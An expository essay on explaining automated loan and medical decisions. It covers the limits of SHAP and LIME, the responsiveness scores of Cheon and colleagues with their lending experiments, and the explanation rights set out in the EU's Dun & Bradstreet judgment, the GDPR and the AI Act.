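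*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides the explanation should also supply the missing knowledge about the model. One of its examples is a model that predicts heart disease. In a plot of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP score for age rose with age. But raising only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk. This can happen because the output is the sum of all the scores plus a constant, and changing the age can alter the other features' scores too.

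If each feature's score depends almost entirely on that feature's own value, the model is provably close to a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Suppose that among similar patients with the same value of a feature, the variance of its score averages at most ε, and that this holds for all d features. Then such a sum approximates the model in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, still a substantial error for a predicted probability.

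The proposed card therefore adds a direct check. The provider varies the age of every patient in the region, records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction, and draws them as two lines around the plot. If the lines are close together, a doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to how the prediction responds to age. If they are far apart, this reading is unsafe. The researchers argue that the person receiving the explanation cannot assume a bank or hospital would avoid using such an erratic model. The two lines come from running the model on changed inputs, so the doctor could learn about the effect of age from them even without the SHAP scores.

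## What people affected by a decision need to know

Someone refused a bank loan may want to get it next time, or may suspect that the bank's records are wrong, that it discriminates, or that its reasons are bad. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025), existing laws are meant to serve most of these aims. US denial notices are meant to help people obtain a better decision, correct errors and detect discrimination, and EU rules to help them contest a decision or ask for human review. In practice, many lenders send a short list of the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. That one list has to serve every aim, although different aims call for different features.

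A small model from the same paper shows how they differ. An invented dataset records whether each of 160 people is at least 60 years old, has savings of at least 60,000, and repaid a loan. For each combination of age and savings categories, the most accurate model predicts what most people in that group did.

| Aged 60 or over | Savings of 60,000 or more | Did not repay | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
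| no | no | 40 | 10 | denied |
| no | yes | 10 | 30 | approved |
| yes | no | 20 | 10 | denied |
| yes | yes | 30 | 10 | denied |

Suppose the bank's file describes an applicant as 63 years old with savings of 80,000. The model denies everyone over 60, so this applicant can do nothing to get approved, and mentioning age is useless as advice. But age is the most important feature for a discrimination claim, because a 40-year-old with the same savings would get the loan.

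Age also matters if the bank has recorded it wrongly. An applicant cannot become younger, but one who is really 36 can ask the bank to correct a mistyped date of birth, and the correction would lead to an approval. The single-change test finds this because it allows any value of a feature, even one the person could not reach. Advice on getting a better decision needs to be limited to values the person can reach.

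Someone who contests the decision needs more than the name of a feature. The 63-year-old could point out that 10 of the 40 older people with savings did repay, and that the model uses no feature that might distinguish those 10 from the other 30. A person may also need to know every ground for the decision. Q, who has no steady income, savings or guarantor, might persuade the bank that a pension counts as steady income, but the denial would stand because having neither savings nor a guarantor is also sufficient for denial. Q therefore needs the complete list of sufficient sets, whereas an applicant who only wants advice needs the contrastive sets.

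### The responsiveness score

To give better advice, Cheon and colleagues score each feature by how often changing it would help. Let $R_j(x)$ be the set of inputs that a person with input x can reach by changing feature j. The responsiveness score is the share of these inputs that get the desired outcome:

$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbb{1}\,[\,f(x')=\text{desired outcome}\,]$$

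The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the person cannot change the feature at all, the score is 0.

Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whose application a model denies.

| Change | Loans, guarantor, age | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off one loan | 2, 0, 24 | approved |
| Pay off two loans | 1, 0, 24 | denied |
| Pay off all three | 0, 0, 24 | approved |
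| Find a guarantor | 3, 1, 24 | approved |

The number of loans scores 2/3 because two of the three possible changes to it work. The guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change their age.

The responsiveness score resembles COUNTER, which also measures how often a new value changes the outcome. But COUNTER weights values by how common they are in the population, while the responsiveness score includes only values the person can reach and weights them equally. In the original loan example, an applicant with income but neither savings nor a guarantor gets a responsiveness score of 1 for each missing feature.

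The inputs a person can reach depend on constraints that someone has to write down. Some constraints apply to a single feature. For example, age cannot change, and the number of late payments must be a whole number. Others link several features. Exactly one of the housing options "own", "rent" and "other" must be true, and someone without a savings account cannot have a balance in it. For discrete features, the algorithm of Cheon and colleagues lists every reachable input. For continuous features, it draws changes at random and rejects those that break a constraint. The list does not depend on the model, so a developer can reuse it to compare several models.

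Cheon and colleagues interpret the score as the chance of success after a random change, which suits a letter that names a feature but not how far to change it. The 24-year-old who reads "number of loans" and pays off two of them will not succeed. A letter that gave the number of loans to pay off would avoid this, and would make the score much less important.

The size of a score can also depend on an arbitrary limit. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000, the bank requires 50,000, and any income from 0 to some maximum counts as reachable. With a maximum of 100,000, half of the reachable incomes lead to an approval. With a maximum of one billion, which Cheon and colleagues mention as a loose limit that fits everyone, nearly all of them do, even though the applicant's prospects are the same.

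Extra limits on what a person can do can raise a score, so a score calculated from indisputable constraints alone is not always an upper bound on the true score, although they state that it is. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, the two other changes are ruled out and the score rises from 2/3 to 1. Extra limits cannot turn a score of 0 into a positive one, so the zeros are more dependable than the exact shares.

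### Reasons that offer no way forward

Standard scores do not distinguish features a person could change to get a different decision from those they could not. In the model with age and savings, consider an applicant over 60 who has little saved. The model approves 40 of the 160 people, so the expected output is 1/4 before any feature is known, and learning either feature lowers it to 0. Age and savings therefore have SHAP scores of −1/8 each. A letter based on these scores would present low savings as half the reason for the denial, but the applicant would still be denied with more savings.

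Savings are relevant in the logical sense, because their absence alone guarantees the denial. The Shapley scores based on guarantees split the credit equally between age and savings. A score can satisfy relevance and still be useless as advice to an applicant, because relevance does not depend on which features people can change.

To see how common this is, Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of three public lending datasets. For each person a model denied, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They chose four because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends giving four reasons in a denial notice. They then checked whether any listed feature had a responsiveness score above zero, which the table calls "helpful". All figures are percentages of the people denied.

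| Data and model | No change helps | One feature is enough | Several must change | SHAP: no helpful feature listed | LIME: no helpful feature listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| FICO, boosted trees | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 82.3 | 93.2 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
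| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 | 65.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

The last two columns make the scoring methods look worse than they are, because they include people whom no list could have helped, since no single feature would have. With logistic regression on the FICO data, a list could have helped 41.0 percent of the people denied. SHAP's lists contained a helpful feature for 22.7 percent of the people denied, or 55 percent of those a list could have helped. LIME's lists did so for 18 percent of those who could have been helped. With boosted trees on the Give Me Some Credit data, that share was about three quarters for both methods. On the German data, SHAP's lists contained a helpful feature for almost nobody, partly because people can change only 9 of the 36 inputs and the lists filled up with the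 other 27.

Removing unchangeable features from the lists helps only partly. With logistic regression on the German data, it raised the share of denied people whose SHAP list included a helpful feature from 0 to 34.9 percent, still less than half of the people a list could have helped. The remaining lists named features that people could change, but changing them would not have helped.

By definition, lists based on responsiveness scores contain only helpful features, so this is not an experimental finding. The more important result is that on the FICO data, 59 percent of people would receive no list with logistic regression, and 75 percent would receive none with boosted trees.

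Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation from people whose prediction cannot change, and notifying developers or regulators. This would spare these people false hope, but they, like the 63-year-old saver, may have the strongest reason to contest the decision or ask whether it discriminates. A better letter would tell them that no change they can make would alter the decision, and would name the features responsible, including age.

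### Amounts and directions

In these experiments, the researchers had divided continuous features into ranges. They then examined a version of the Give Me Some Credit data that kept the features continuous, using a boosted-tree model that denied 23,459 people. For each person and each changeable feature, they tried 500 random values. If one value in a hundred reversed the denial, the chance of missing all of them would be below 1 percent, though the search could miss narrower ranges.

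One applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent, denied them at 55 percent, and approved them again below about 50 percent. If they had followed the advice to use less credit, they could therefore have cut their use to 55 percent and been denied again. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that led to an approval was a drop of at least 581.

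SHAP lists included monthly income for 48.1 percent of the people denied, but changing it could help in only about a fifth of these cases. Fewer than 7 percent of SHAP or LIME lists contained even one feature that worked as a reader would expect, meaning that any change in the usual direction beyond some threshold led to approval. No list consisted entirely of such features.

A bank that tells an applicant to earn less is describing its classifier correctly, but part of the problem is the classifier, and the bank should probably fix it before sending that advice. Cheon and colleagues note that a linear model avoids these reversals, though on the FICO data it still left 22.2 percent of denied applicants with no way to get approved.

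### When the other features do not stay fixed

In life, changing one feature often changes others, and the responsiveness score allows for this by writing the new input as

$$x'=x+v+z(v)$$

where v is the change that the person makes to one feature and z(v) contains the changes to other features that follow from it. Cheon and colleagues give the example of account history. Nobody can add years to the history of an account without growing older.

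Suppose a bank approves customers who are at most 60 years old and have had an account for at least five years. A 57-year-old customer opened an account a year ago. Changing only the account history to five years would get the customer approved, so the feature passes the single-change test. But the customer will be 61 when the account is five years old. Every reachable input therefore leads to a denial, and the responsiveness score for account history is 0.

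Consequences can also help. A steady income alone would not get Q the loan, but Q may save some of it and have both income and savings after a year. Income scores 1 if z(v) includes those savings and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is therefore reliable only if the constraints include the consequences that matter.

A person will certainly grow older but may not save part of their wages. Cheon and colleagues restrict their experiments to consequences that are certain, and warn that assumptions about uncertain ones are hard to verify for an individual. A later paper, *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits*, lets an auditor specify a distribution over the consequences, and *Reliable Models via Responsiveness Verification* also allows for biased or missing data. The auditor still has to decide how likely someone in Q's position is to save.

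If no consequences follow, Q has to make two changes, and each of the three features scores 0. The scores alone do not show whether Q's case is hopeless or requires several changes together. Cheon and colleagues can distinguish these possibilities by searching all the inputs a person could reach, and they propose warning people in Q's position not to treat the features as independent. Q would learn more from the contrastive sets, which pair income with savings and income with a guarantor. From a plain list of all three features, Q could conclude that savings and a guarantor are enough, and acting on that would lead to another denial.

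### What the law requires

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give people the "principal reasons" for denying them credit. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders have adopted attribution scores as a principled way to select these reasons, while the rules don't specify how to construct an explanation. A list of only helpful features would fit the phrase "principal reasons" poorly. If the model denied the 63-year-old because of age, age was a principal reason, even though the applicant cannot change it.

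European law has moved closer to explaining decisions by how changed inputs would affect them. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

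A statement that several features have equal weight, which is a very simple set of importance scores, did not enable the customer to work out why she had failed. A court-appointed expert proposed disclosing much more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the scores of other people over a year. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

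Under paragraph 62 of the judgment, delivered on 27 February 2025, a national court could instead find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible, for profiling of this kind, to tell the person "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states that this "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text requires companies to provide such information in every case.

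The paragraph describes changes to inputs, so a company could comply by running its model again with other values. The impossibility theorems show that complete and linear attribution scores cannot in general replace such runs. The judgment does not specify which changes to report. Its reasoning suggests that they should include changes to features a person cannot alter, because it states that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A company that reported only changes a person could make would leave out age and sex, which may be the best grounds for a challenge.

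The judgment also distinguishes contesting a decision from checking one's data. The right to check whether the data are correct comes from a different part of the same GDPR article and doesn't depend on whether an entry affected the result. This makes sense because someone may want to correct an error that could affect the next decision. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests. The Austrian rule that generally let trade secrets override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law.

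These GDPR rules concern decisions a company bases solely on automated processing. A proposal from November 2025 would amend the regulation, but Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The Act does not entitle them to advice on how to get a different decision.

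According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The postponed provisions include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. Going by the wording of the two texts, this right is in force as of late 2026, but it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before the definition applies.

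### What people ask of an explanation

Research on people also supports explaining a decision by what would have changed it. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* draws on psychology and philosophy, and finds that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes instead of seeking a complete account.

People can have different comparisons in mind when they ask about a decision. Q may ask why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, why a neighbour got one, or why the bank approved a similar application last year. If the neighbour has income and savings, those two features explain why the neighbour got a loan. The difference from last year may have nothing to do with Q's features, because the bank may have replaced its model. A single list of features cannot answer all of these questions, however good its scores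 are.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine what must be true for a list of features to be useful. A change in a feature must correspond to something a person can do, the feature must matter only for the decision in question, and the model must stay the same. Each assumption can fail for a loan applicant. An applicant who is told to increase their savings is not told how. Moving money out of a pension fund would raise the savings figure but could leave the applicant worse off in old age. The lender may also have changed its model by the time the applicant has spent two years saving.

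In their lending experiments, Cheon and colleagues checked whether changing a listed feature could have led to an approval. The experiments involved no readers, so they did not test whether people understand such a list, choose a sensible change or succeed in making it. Their results therefore do not settle how much these problems matter. The figures show how often following the list could not have worked, and in practice it would fail at least that often.

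### What a narrow guarantee is good for

None of the formal properties meets all of these needs, but a narrow property can still be worth guaranteeing if people use it only for the conclusion it supports. For example, under the dummy axiom, an exact nonzero score for race proves that the model uses race. A person who suspects discrimination can rely on this without knowing anything else about the model. This holds for interventional SHAP scores but not for conditional ones, and a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores race.

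A positive responsiveness score guarantees that at least one reachable value of the feature would have led the current model to approve the applicant. The change may still be difficult or unaffordable, and the bank may have a new model by the time the applicant returns. But if the bank lists only features with positive scores, it won't tell applicants to work on features that could never have helped them. In the experiments, SHAP and LIME highlighted such features for many applicants.

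A bank can make the guarantee more useful by stating which change would have altered the decision. For example, it could tell the 24-year-old with three loans that it would have approved the same application with a guarantor. The bank can check this claim by running the classifier once on the changed application.
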